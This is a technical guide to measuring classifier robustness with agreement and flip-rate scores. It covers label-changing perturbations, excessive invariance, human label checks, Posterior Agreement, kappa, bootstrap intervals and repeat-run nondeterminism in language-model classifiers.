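In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show a handwritten 3 from MNIST that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. A robustness test that allows changes of up to 20 pixels would count the correct output "5" as a flip and the incorrect output "3" as a match.

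Perturbing text can also change the correct answer. For example, a tester who perturbs a threat filter's inputs by inserting one common word at random could turn "I will hurt you" into "I will never hurt you". A good filter blocks the original and allows the copy, which counts as a flip. A filter that reacts only to the words "hurt you" blocks both and passes the test. Language models can also introduce negations when they paraphrase, which is presumably why the paraphrasing prompt in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) includes an instruction to avoid them.

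A few such pairs can reverse a comparison between two models. In this invented example, the perturbation changes the correct answer in 20 of 1,000 pairs:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips among the 980 pairs with an unchanged correct answer | 30 | 30 |
| Flips among the 20 pairs with a new correct answer | 18 | 0 |
| Agreement score | 0.952 | 0.970 |

Filters A and B are equally stable under harmless changes, and A is far better at detecting meaningful ones, yet B gets the higher score. More than a third of A's flips are correct. In general, if the perturbation changes the correct answer for a share $q$ of the pairs, a perfect classifier scores $1-q$, and a difference of up to $q$ between two models could come entirely from those pairs.

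### Excessive invariance

Researchers call Filter B's fault excessive invariance, meaning that the output stays the same under changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated an extreme case by building an image classifier that they could run backwards. The classifier turns an image into a long list of numbers from which it can recover the exact image, but only 1,000 of those numbers, one raw score per class, determine its output. The researchers combined the raw scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the classifier backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the classifier gave them exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first.

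This network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet images, about as many as some standard networks of the time. A search-based version of the method also worked on ResNet-152, a standard network that can't be run backwards, although the scores then matched only approximately. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the usual training objective, which encourages a network to find enough evidence to predict the training labels but doesn't reward it for using the remaining evidence.

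Those changes replaced most of the picture, so nobody would include them in a robustness test. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand any perturbation within a set pixel distance were more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers to small changes that alter the correct answer.

Tramèr and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff that arises because pixel distance doesn't match what people see. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by exactly the same distance as adding random noise that people can't notice. A network that ignores every change of that size will label the pineapple a goldfinch. A network that ignores only smaller changes may still react to the noise. A better distance measure would solve the problem, but they prove that constructing one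 that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a measure could be used to label each new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

They then measured the effect on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used the difference to alter the digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

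| Permitted change | Altered by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 30% of its range | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 30% of its range | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 40% of its range | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 40% of its range | Hand | 88% |

All the raters gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% of them agreed on the other two.

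When a change to a few pixels led people to relabel a digit, an ordinary network gave the new label 80% of the time, while five networks designed to be robust gave it 27–58% of the time. When every pixel could change by up to 40%, the figures were 51% for the ordinary network and 8–27% for the robust ones.

A network with a mathematical guarantee did no better. Its developers had proved that it would give the original label to at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 40% per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program altered within that limit, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave the altered digit only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but people saw a different digit in many of the altered images, so keeping the original label was a mistake.

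These results are for image models from 2017 to 2019. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task for which anyone had trained strongly robust networks. The experiments show that training for agreement can produce excessive invariance, but we can't infer from them how common the fault is in current models.

### How often perturbations change the answer

The rate depends heavily on how the tester produces the perturbations. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) studied five programs that generate images to make a classifier fail. These programs assume that each generated image keeps the label of the image it started from. To check this, Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online and had two people label each image. The table gives the percentage of recognisable images that kept their label. SVHN is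 a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Generator | How it changes the image | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Changes the lighting or adds patches | 92 | 79 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | Adds slight noise | 99 | 50 | 95 |
| DeepJanus | Redraws the digit's outline | 93 | 9 | not tested |
| Sinvad | Changes the compressed code of a generative model | 58 | 9 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Changes the early layers of a generative model | 54 | 46 | 100 |

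Each digit percentage comes from at most 100 images and each ImageNet percentage from at most 20. All the images in each dataset started from one class, the digit 5 or pizza, so the exact percentages might not hold for other classes.

A perturbed image can look natural but no longer have the original label. People recognised 90% of Sinvad's SVHN images as house numbers, but most showed a different digit from the original. Two automated validators, which check whether an image resembles the training data, accepted all of them. A later comparison, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), used 364 human assessors instead of validators of this kind, because such validators don't check whether the label is preserved.

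Ordinary noise or small rotations probably change the correct answer much less often than the perturbations Riccio and Tonella examined. They looked only at images that had changed the classifier's output, and turning a 5 into another digit is an effective way to change an accurate classifier's output. Any search for changed outputs will favour perturbations that change the correct answer, so a tester who uses one needs to check the results especially carefully.

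#### Synonyms

Attacks on text classifiers can also change the correct answer. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's output changes. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one film review, TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "riveting" into "baffling". The classifier changed its output from positive to negative, which was arguably correct for the altered review.

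Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until raters mostly agreed that the substitutions preserved the meaning, and added a grammar checker. On IMDB film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. This drop shows that a classifier's apparent fragility can depend mostly on how loosely the tester defines a synonym. Some of the lost successes may still have been valid, since stricter thresholds also exclude some good synonyms.

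Results are more favourable when people are asked to label the altered text instead of judging whether its meaning has changed. In *SemAttack* (2022), people labelled 50 altered Yelp reviews with 93.9% accuracy, 2% below their accuracy on clean ones. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) also reports a 2% drop, on IMDB reviews. The inventors of the attacks ran both checks, so some caution is appropriate. However, *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared several attacks and found that over 80% of the successful examples from each algorithm kept their sentiment, compared with only 58% of those written by people.

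These findings are compatible, because a clumsy synonym can spoil the meaning of a sentence but still leave it recognisably positive. Conversely, Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Modern English from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. An agreement score therefore requires checking that the label is preserved, rather than the meaning.

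#### Paraphrases written by language models

Recent checks of model-written perturbations also depend on what the judge has to decide. Romanou and colleagues judged perturbations by their effect on the task, checking whether they changed the expected answer or removed information needed to find it. In their benchmark, 99.8% of the cases passed. A language model judged 100 examples for each combination of test and perturbation, and three experts also labelled 35 per combination for the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted words. The paraphrases deserve a little more suspicion because GPT-4o both wrote them and served as a judge.

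Tran instead had a language model judge whether 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning. It judged that the meaning was the same for 100% of formatting changes and 74% of word-level changes. It did so for only 15% of perturbations that deliberately changed the content, so it usually detected those changes. But it made some odd decisions, such as accepting a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France".

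Human checks of paraphrases are often small or hard to interpret. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and 262 passed a check of their meaning, constraints, English and change of wording. The researchers read 50 and found no change of meaning, but that result is compatible with a true rate of changed meaning of nearly 6%. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether each pair of paraphrased prompts set the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. This average could come from mild doubts about every pair or serious problems with a few, so it doesn't give testers the figure they need, which is the share of pairs in which the correct answer changed.

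### Testing that the output changes when it should

Even with perfectly label-preserving perturbations, an agreement score can't detect excessive invariance. That takes a second test, in which the output ought to change.

Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, are one way to do this. People who know the task make small edits to test inputs, usually so that the correct answer changes, and label the results. For the content filter, a contrast set could pair "I will hurt you" with "I will never hurt you", and "I'm going to kill you" with "This heat is going to kill me". Because every version has a label, the tester can check whether the filter classifies both members of each pair correctly, not merely whether its output changed. The drawback is that people have to write and label the edits.

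CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in the same year, includes directional tests. The tester specifies which way the output should move, as in the ISO/IEC draft's example of adding a positive phrase. Adding "and I mean it" to a threat, for example, shouldn't lower the filter's threat score. One rule can apply to thousands of unlabelled inputs, so these tests take less work than a contrast set. They provide weaker evidence, though, since a score can move in the right direction and still end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

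#### Flip rate as a function of strength

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, combine both tests in one measure. They rate each perturbation by how much it ought to affect the answer. Strength 0 means that the change doesn't interfere with the model's original reasoning, and strength 3 means that it clearly shifts support to another of the available answers. This differs from strength in the sense of how much noise or how many typing errors the tester adds. They then compute a separate flip rate for each strength $s$:

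$$FR(s) = \frac{\text{number of flips at strength } s}{\text{number of perturbations at strength } s}$$

A good model has a low $FR(0)$ and a high $FR(3)$. Le and colleagues use the difference, $FR(3)-FR(0)$, as an overall score.

The rating has to take the task into account. For example, one of their questions is how the mass of a litre of feathers compares with that of a litre of iron nails. The perturbed version has two litres of nails, which changes the meaning, but the feathers are still lighter, so the strength is 0. However, the model's new answer was that the feathers were heavier. Automatic measures of text similarity can't distinguish a change in meaning from a change in the correct answer. The cosine distance between numerical representations of the two texts had a correlation of about −0.10 with a human annotator's strength ratings, compared with 0.89 for a language model that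 had the question, the reasoning and the rating guide.

Le and colleagues tested four small language models on 230 questions from each of four datasets, using another model to insert mistakes into the questions. Nearly all the models responded well to strong changes, but $FR(0)$ was frequently above 20%. On a set of science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer under 84% of strong perturbations and about 15% of negligible ones. The main problem was excessive sensitivity, whereas Tramèr and colleagues found excessive invariance. However, the Llama model changed its answer only 29% of the time at strength 3 when the perturbation altered its written reasoning instead of the question.

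They also found a labelling error in the opposite direction. An earlier study had inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and expected the answers to change. More than half of those mistakes were weak, so many of the unchanged answers were reasonable.

The two flip rates are more informative than their difference. A model with rates of 90% and 30% gets the same overall score as one with 60% and 0%, though their faults are quite different. A model that flips at strength 3 may still give the wrong new answer. Because the ratings start from the model's original reasoning, which may be wrong, the measure tests consistency better than correctness. The ratings also rely mainly on one annotator. A second annotator checked only 36 perturbations, and the two often disagreed about intermediate strengths for changes to the reasoning.

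### A procedure for checking labels

1. **Draw a random sample for each operator.** Include matches as well as flips. Checking only the flips would show that many of Filter A's were correct, but it would miss all of Filter B's errors on the changed pairs. If flips are rare, label an extra batch and report it separately.

2. **Ask people for the correct answer.** Show them the perturbed copy without the model's output or the original label, and mix in some clean inputs to see how often they make mistakes or disagree anyway. If the task has no fixed classes, show both versions and ask whether the same answer is correct for both. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

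3. **Make the sample large enough for the claim.** If none of $n$ randomly chosen copies has a new correct answer, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. This gives 3% for 100 copies. If 5 copies in 100 have changed, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. With 20 in 400, the range narrows to about 3–8%. To interpret a two-point difference between models, a tester therefore needs at least 150 copies, all of them unchanged. Labelling several hundred items is feasible. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators labelled 400 images to choose a safety classifier.

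4. **Keep disputed items as a separate group.** Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which their two assessors disagreed about validity, which removed 24–32% of the SVHN images, depending on the generator. Discarding that many can hide a serious problem with the perturbation. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) instead reports an ambiguity score, the share of images for which people couldn't decide whether the label had survived. A third annotator or a discussion can settle some disputes. For the rest, give a range. If 188 of 200 copies keep their answer, 4 change it and 8 remain disputed, the rate of change is between 2% and 6%. If people also disagree about the clean input, the perturbation probably isn't to blame.

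5. **Correct the test set.** *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adjusts an attack's success rate by counting only the examples that people judge to have kept their meaning. An agreement score needs the same correction for matches as well as flips. Remove every pair with a new correct answer, whatever the model did, and use the same remaining pairs for every model. The removed pairs already have human labels, so they can go into the test where the output should change. If an operator changes many answers, weaken it or drop it, because the unlabelled pairs will contain the same problem.

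6. **Test any automatic judge before relying on it.** Compare its decisions with the human labels, and include some pairs whose correct answer has definitely changed. Use a different model from the one that wrote the perturbations. A strict threshold may help. *SPARTA* (2025), for instance, accepts a paraphrase only if the judge gives it 5 out of 5. However, a strict judge may also reject unusual but valid wordings, which can make the remaining test easier, so report how many pairs it removed.

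## Computing the score

Once the tester has label-preserving perturbations, they need to decide what to compare and how to average the results. The same outputs can produce quite different agreement scores depending on these choices. The steps below cover the choices in the order they arise.

### Step 1: Choose the reference output

The tester usually compares each perturbed output with the clean output. This works well for measuring how often a perturbation would change a decision. However, it relies on one clean output per input, so if that output happens to be the unusual one, every perturbed copy counts as a flip.

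For video and other sequences, the tester can compare each frame with the previous one, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do for most of ImageNet-P. Frames with random noise have no natural order, so they compare each noisy frame with the clean image. They also suggest comparing frames two steps apart if a tester wants perturbations that cause more flips.

Sometimes no version is the original. For example, a developer may have ten wordings of the same instruction to a language model, none of them more authentic than the others. In that case the tester can compare all pairs of variants. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, compute the pairwise agreement for each input. With the terms rearranged, their formula is

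$$P = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{V} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{V - 1}$$

where $V$ is the number of variants, $n_c$ is the number of variants for which the model outputs class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. This is the probability that two different variants, picked at random, get the same output. The overall score is the average over all inputs.

Suppose a model labels a message "safe" under four wordings and "unsafe" under a fifth. With a "safe" wording as the reference, three of the other four match it, so the score is 0.75. With the "unsafe" wording as the reference, none match, so the score is 0. Pairwise agreement averages the scores over all five possible references: $\frac{4}{5} \times \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{0}{4} = 0.6$. This avoids an arbitrary choice of reference, but the result is not directly comparable with a score that uses a clean reference.

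Hejabi and colleagues applied the formula to a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 wordings each. Pairwise agreement ranged from 47% to 85%.

### Step 2: Choose which part of the output to compare

Most testers compare only the predicted class. This is the right choice if the class is the only output anyone uses, but it misses changes that leave the class the same, such as a drop in the probability of "cat" from 0.99 to 0.51.

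If users see a ranked list, such as five suggested tags for a photograph, the tester can compare the lists from before and after the perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up how many places each of the top five classes moves, counting any class that leaves the list as sixth. Swapping the first two classes gives a distance of 2, and reversing the whole list gives 12. If the fifth class drops out, it adds 1 to the distance however far it falls.

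A simpler alternative ignores the order and divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Two top-five lists with four items in common score 4/6, or 0.67. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare explanations that rank the input words by their importance to a text classifier's output. With BERT, an older language model, the most important word changed in 47.5% of cases, and the top-five overlap averaged 0.62. The most important word changed in 47.1% of the cases where the predicted class stayed the same, so a stable class is poor evidence that the classifier still relies on the same words.

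Comparing probabilities would detect the fall from 0.99 to 0.51. Hendrycks and Dietterich decided against this because models differ in calibration, meaning how well their probabilities match how often they are right. An overconfident model and an underconfident one can make the same decisions with very different probabilities. Some scores combine label stability with changes in confidence, mainly to judge single predictions.

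#### Posterior Agreement

Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, propose a probability-based alternative called Posterior Agreement. It uses the raw scores $F_k(x)$ that the model gives to each of $K$ classes:

1. Multiply every raw score by a number $\beta \geq 0$ and convert the results to probabilities, $p(k \mid x) = e^{\beta F_k(x)} / \sum_j e^{\beta F_j(x)}$. At $\beta = 0$, all classes are equally probable. A large $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the top class.
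2. For each clean input $x_i$ and its perturbed copy $x_i'$, compute the overlap $\sum_k p(k \mid x_i)\,p(k \mid x_i')$. This is the chance that two labels, one drawn from each set of probabilities, match.
3. Average the logarithm of $K$ times the overlap, and choose the $\beta$ that makes this average as large as possible:

$$\text{PA} = \max_{\beta \geq 0}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\Big(K \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid x_i)\, p(k \mid x_i')\Big)$$

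The score lies between 0 and $\log K$. If no output flips, a large $\beta$ pushes every overlap towards 1 and the score towards its maximum. If an output flips, the score can't approach its maximum this way, because a large $\beta$ would make that pair's overlap almost zero and its logarithm very negative.

Unlike the agreement score, Posterior Agreement distinguishes a confident reversal from a marginal one. In an invented example with two classes and ten pairs, the output stays the same on nine pairs, with a margin of 2 before and after the perturbation, and flips on the tenth. If the tenth output goes from a margin of 2 for one class to a margin of 2 for the other, Posterior Agreement is 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69. If both of those margins are 0.2 instead, Posterior Agreement is 0.61. The agreement score is 0.9 in both cases.

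Posterior Agreement also corrects for the simplest calibration problem. Doubling all of a model's raw scores makes the model look more confident but doesn't change its Posterior Agreement, because the best $\beta$ halves. The measure doesn't correct for overconfidence on only some inputs.

Carvalho and colleagues claim that Posterior Agreement separates robust from fragile models more reliably than measures based on accuracy, and that it needs no labels. In their attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attack failure rate (the share of attacks that failed) overrated an undefended network, especially when the attacks were weak, while Posterior Agreement consistently rated it as fragile. On ImageNet, both measures ranked the defences in the same order, but the attack failure rate did so only once the attacker had altered about 80% of the images.

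They also used Posterior Agreement to decide which stage of training to keep, on digit images where colour was a misleading clue. Accuracy on the shifted test sets ranged from 2.8 percentage points lower to 16.6 points higher than when they chose by accuracy on held-out images, and it was higher in most cases. This is fairly good evidence that the measure is informative, though it comes from the measure's inventors and one artificial dataset.

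Posterior Agreement still compares the model only with itself. A constant classifier gets the maximum score, which Carvalho and colleagues consider correct because no perturbation affects its output. In one of their experiments, accuracy fell as they changed more properties of the images, but Posterior Agreement stayed level or rose slightly. The metric also requires the classifier's raw scores, which many commercial services don't reveal, and a value of 0.37 means less to most readers than "one output in ten changed". Posterior Agreement is best used as a supplement to the flip rate.

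### Step 3: Choose how to combine perturbations

A tester who uses several perturbations can average their agreement scores or count the inputs whose output stayed the same under every perturbation. These two figures can differ considerably.

Suppose a tester applies three perturbations to 1,000 inputs and each flips 70 outputs. The agreement score is 93% for each perturbation, so the mean is also 93%. The share of inputs that are stable under all three depends on which outputs flip:

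| Which inputs flip | Inputs that flip at least once | Stable under all three |
|---|---|---|
| The same 70 each time | 70 | 93% |
| Unrelated inputs each time | about 196 | about 80% |
| A different 70 each time, with no overlap | 210 | 79% |

The mean across the three perturbations estimates how often a perturbation leaves the output unchanged, if all three are equally common. The share of inputs that are stable under all three can only stay the same or fall as the tester adds perturbations, so a model that scores 85% under twenty perturbations may be more robust than one that scores 90% under three. This share is not a worst-case result, because an untested perturbation might change the output for any of the inputs counted as stable.

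Both figures come from the same runs, so it usually makes sense to report both. If they are close together, most of the flips come from a small group of fragile inputs that someone can inspect. If they are far apart, each perturbation affects different inputs, and fixing one weakness probably won't fix the others.

#### The ImageNet-P flip rate

ImageNet-P is a well-known example of a more elaborate average. Hendrycks and Dietterich start with $m$ sequences of $n$ frames for each perturbation $p$. Each sequence gives $n-1$ comparisons, either between neighbouring frames or, for noise, with the clean image. The flip probability of a network $f$ is the share of these comparisons in which the output differs:

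$$\text{FP}_p^f = \frac{\text{number of flips}}{m(n-1)}$$

They then divide by AlexNet's flip probability on the same perturbation:

$$\text{FR}_p^f = \frac{\text{FP}_p^f}{\text{FP}_p^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean Flip Rate (mFR) is the average of these ratios over the ten perturbations. ResNet-50's mFR is 58%, but its average flip probability is only about 8%. The second figure comes from multiplying each ratio by AlexNet's flip probability for the same perturbation, which Hendrycks and Dietterich list in an appendix, and averaging the results.

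The division can also reverse the order of a network's weaknesses, as these figures for ResNet-50 show:

| Perturbation | AlexNet's flip probability | Ratio | ResNet-50's flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 5.9% | 0.72 | 4.3% |
| Brightness | 4.9% | 0.62 | 3.0% |
| Change of scale | 23.5% | 0.48 | 11.3% |
| Sideways movement | 11.0% | 0.44 | 4.8% |

ResNet-50's output flips more than twice as often under changes of scale as under zoom blur, yet its ratio for scale is much lower. That ratio is low only because AlexNet is so unstable under the same perturbation. The mFR is a reasonable way to compare networks on this benchmark, but a developer deciding which weakness to fix needs the flip probabilities.

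### Step 4: Break the score down by class

An overall score can hide a serious problem with a rare class. Suppose a content filter flags 50 of 1,000 messages. After a perturbation, 25 of those flags vanish and 5 new ones appear:

| | Flagged after perturbation | Not flagged after perturbation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged when clean | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Not flagged when clean | 5 | 945 | 950 |
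| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The output is the same for 970 of the 1,000 messages, so the agreement score is 97%, even though the filter no longer flags half of the messages it originally flagged. The score is high because most messages are harmless and stay unflagged.

One response is to correct for the agreement we would expect by chance. Imagine that the filter flagged 5% of the clean messages and 3% of the perturbed ones, but at random. Both outputs would be "flagged" with probability $0.05 \times 0.03 = 0.0015$ and both "not flagged" with probability $0.95 \times 0.97 = 0.9215$. The expected agreement is therefore 92.3%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two sets of judgements, measures how much of the remaining distance to 100% the filter covers:

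$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.97 - 0.923}{1 - 0.923} \approx 0.61$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. This filter's kappa of 0.61 describes its robustness more accurately than its observed agreement of 97%.

Kappa has its own weakness, which is that it depends on how common each class is. Take a filter that always keeps 90% of its flags and adds flags to 1% of the other messages, and test it on two sets of 1,000 messages:

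| | 500 messages flagged when clean | 10 messages flagged when clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flags lost | 50 | 1 |
| New flags | 5 | 10 |
| Agreement score | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.0% | 97.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The filter is equally stable in both tests, but on the second set its agreement score is higher and its kappa is much lower. When one class dominates, chance agreement is close to 100%, so even a few flips lower kappa sharply. Kappa values are therefore not comparable between test sets with different mixtures of classes. If the model gives the same output every time, kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

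Hejabi and colleagues left out Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of judgements, because of this problem. They report raw agreement and F1, a measure of correctness that is low when a model misses most cases of a class or wrongly flags many cases. Agreement alone would have been misleading on a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where their untrained model had a pairwise agreement of 85% but an F1 of only 11 out of 100. A model that almost always answers "no" would produce figures like these.

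The clearest solution is to report agreement separately for each predicted class. For the filter in the first example, 25 of the 50 flagged messages kept their flag (50%), and 945 of the 950 others stayed unflagged (99.5%). Reporting both rates makes the low agreement on flagged messages visible, and neither rate depends on how many messages in the test set fall in the other class.

The tester should group the inputs by their clean output and say so. Grouping by the perturbed output would instead measure how many of the messages flagged after perturbation were also flagged before it, which here is 25 out of 30, or 83%. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which checks a language model's classifications by running them twice, reports consistency for each label but groups by the later run. With more than two classes, a full table of clean against perturbed outputs also shows which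 classes the outputs changed to.

### Step 5: Calculate the uncertainty

A different sample of inputs would have given a slightly different score. If each input has one perturbed copy, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the agreement score and $n$ the number of inputs. If 930 of 1,000 outputs are unchanged, the result is 93% plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. Two models that score 93% and 94% may therefore be equally stable, although a paired test on the same inputs can detect smaller differences than comparing their intervals can.

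The interval for a single class is wider because fewer inputs belong to it. For the filter that kept 25 of 50 flags, the interval is 50% plus or minus 14 points. A tester who cares mostly about a rare class should add more inputs that the model assigns to it. The formula is unreliable with only a few flips. With no flips, it gives an interval of zero width, and the $3/n$ rule from the label check is more useful.

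Testers often make several perturbed copies of each input, but the results for copies of the same input are not independent. An input close to the boundary between two classes may flip under most perturbations, while a clear one may not flip under any. If a tester makes ten copies of each of 1,000 inputs and treats the results as 10,000 independent pairs, the interval is plus or minus 0.5 points. But if every input flips on either all ten copies or none, the extra copies add no information, and the correct interval is still plus or minus 1.6 points.

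The remedy is to resample inputs rather than pairs. This method, the bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs at random from the original 1,000. Put each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include all the perturbed copies of each input drawn, and compute the agreement score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

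The same procedure works for kappa, for the share of inputs stable under every perturbation and for agreement within a class.

Zhang and colleagues tested 200 texts with 18 perturbation settings each, or 3,600 cases per model and dataset. For BERT on film reviews, the most important word changed in 59% of cases, with a published interval of 57.4% to 60.7%. That is about the width expected from 3,600 independent cases, but it is too narrow if some reviews are generally more fragile than others. In the extreme case, where each review's most important word changes under all 18 settings or none, the interval would be plus or minus 7 points.

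These intervals cover only the choice of inputs. They don't show how much the score would change with another set of perturbations.

### Step 6: Measure repeat-run disagreement

A conventional image classifier on one machine usually gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but a language model used to classify text often does not. Repeat-run disagreement is how often a model gives different outputs when run twice on the same input. If this rate is 5%, a perturbation with no effect will still appear to have a flip rate of about 5%.

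#### Why the output changes

One cause is that language models are designed to choose each token partly at random, with the amount of randomness controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token. Lowering the temperature helps but doesn't always solve the problem. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested language models as judges of other models' answers. Moving from temperature 1 to temperature 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

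The remaining disagreement probably comes from rounding. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) isolates this effect using probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. The researchers changed only the batch size. When the model used 32-bit numbers, no probe output changed. When it used bfloat16, a common format that keeps only two or three significant digits, 0.1% of outputs changed when the probe was applied to the prompt, and 3.6% changed when it was applied after the model had written 20 tokens. Most of the increase came from cases where the model had written different text. A classifier that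 writes out its reasoning before it answers may therefore be less repeatable than one that answers immediately.

Tiny numerical differences mainly change a model's output when two options are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared 32,640 token choices by a small model when it processed each text alone and when it processed texts in batches of 32. The choice changed in 62 cases, and in all of them the margin had been below 0.05. Mild perturbations also flip near-ties first, so a tester can easily confuse the two effects.

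#### How large it is

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Ayyagari measured the flip rate, or how often repeated runs disagreed, for four language models judging which of two answers was better. Each model ran ten times on identical inputs, with a fixed version and temperature 0. On one benchmark, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the items where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, its flip rate was about 40%, which implies that roughly one item in eight was unstable. All the models ran on the same cloud platform, so the figures might differ on others.

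Other measurements vary just as widely:

- In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), language models classified pieces of software code three times. Depending on the model and the prompt, between 0% and 25% of the labels differed between repetitions.
- *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) used three models to sort survey answers into categories, twice each at temperature 0. Mistral NeMo gave identical results both times, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed minimal differences.

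There is no typical value that a tester could simply assume. They have to measure it for their own model, prompt and task.

#### How to separate it from the perturbation

At a minimum, the tester runs each clean input twice before testing any perturbation. If the two runs always match, the tester can attribute later flips, or changes in the output, to the perturbation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* calls this an identity control and reports no flips in it.

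If the runs don't always match, the tester needs several runs of both the clean and the perturbed inputs. The perturbed inputs need their own repeats because a perturbation can make the model less certain, and therefore less repeatable, without changing its most likely answer. The tester then computes three disagreement rates: $D_{cc}$ between pairs of clean runs, $D_{pp}$ between pairs of perturbed runs, and $D_{cp}$ between a clean run and a perturbed one. The part that repeat-run disagreement doesn't explain is

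$$\text{excess} = D_{cp} - \frac{D_{cc} + D_{pp}}{2}$$

Suppose two clean runs disagree 4% of the time, two perturbed runs disagree 6% of the time, and a clean run and a perturbed run disagree 8% of the time. The excess is 3 points, which is 8 minus the average of 4 and 6. The 8% is still worth reporting, since it is how often a user would see a different output. But 4 of the 8 points would remain if the perturbation did nothing, because clean runs disagree that often with each other. The 1 point not covered by these 4 or by the excess arises because perturbed runs are less repeatable than clean ones.

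The average excess is zero if the perturbation leaves the probability of each output unchanged, even if the outputs vary from run to run. A partial change in these probabilities produces a smaller excess than a complete one. If a model flags a message in 90% of clean runs and 60% of perturbed runs, the excess for that message is 9 points. If the model always flags the message in clean runs and never flags it in perturbed runs, the excess is 100 points.

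Four precautions make the measurement more reliable:

1. **Keep everything else fixed.** This includes the model version, the prompt, the temperature and the output format. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the software couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's free-text answers, so he later forced the models to use a fixed format. Unreadable outputs need their own category, or they will look like flips.
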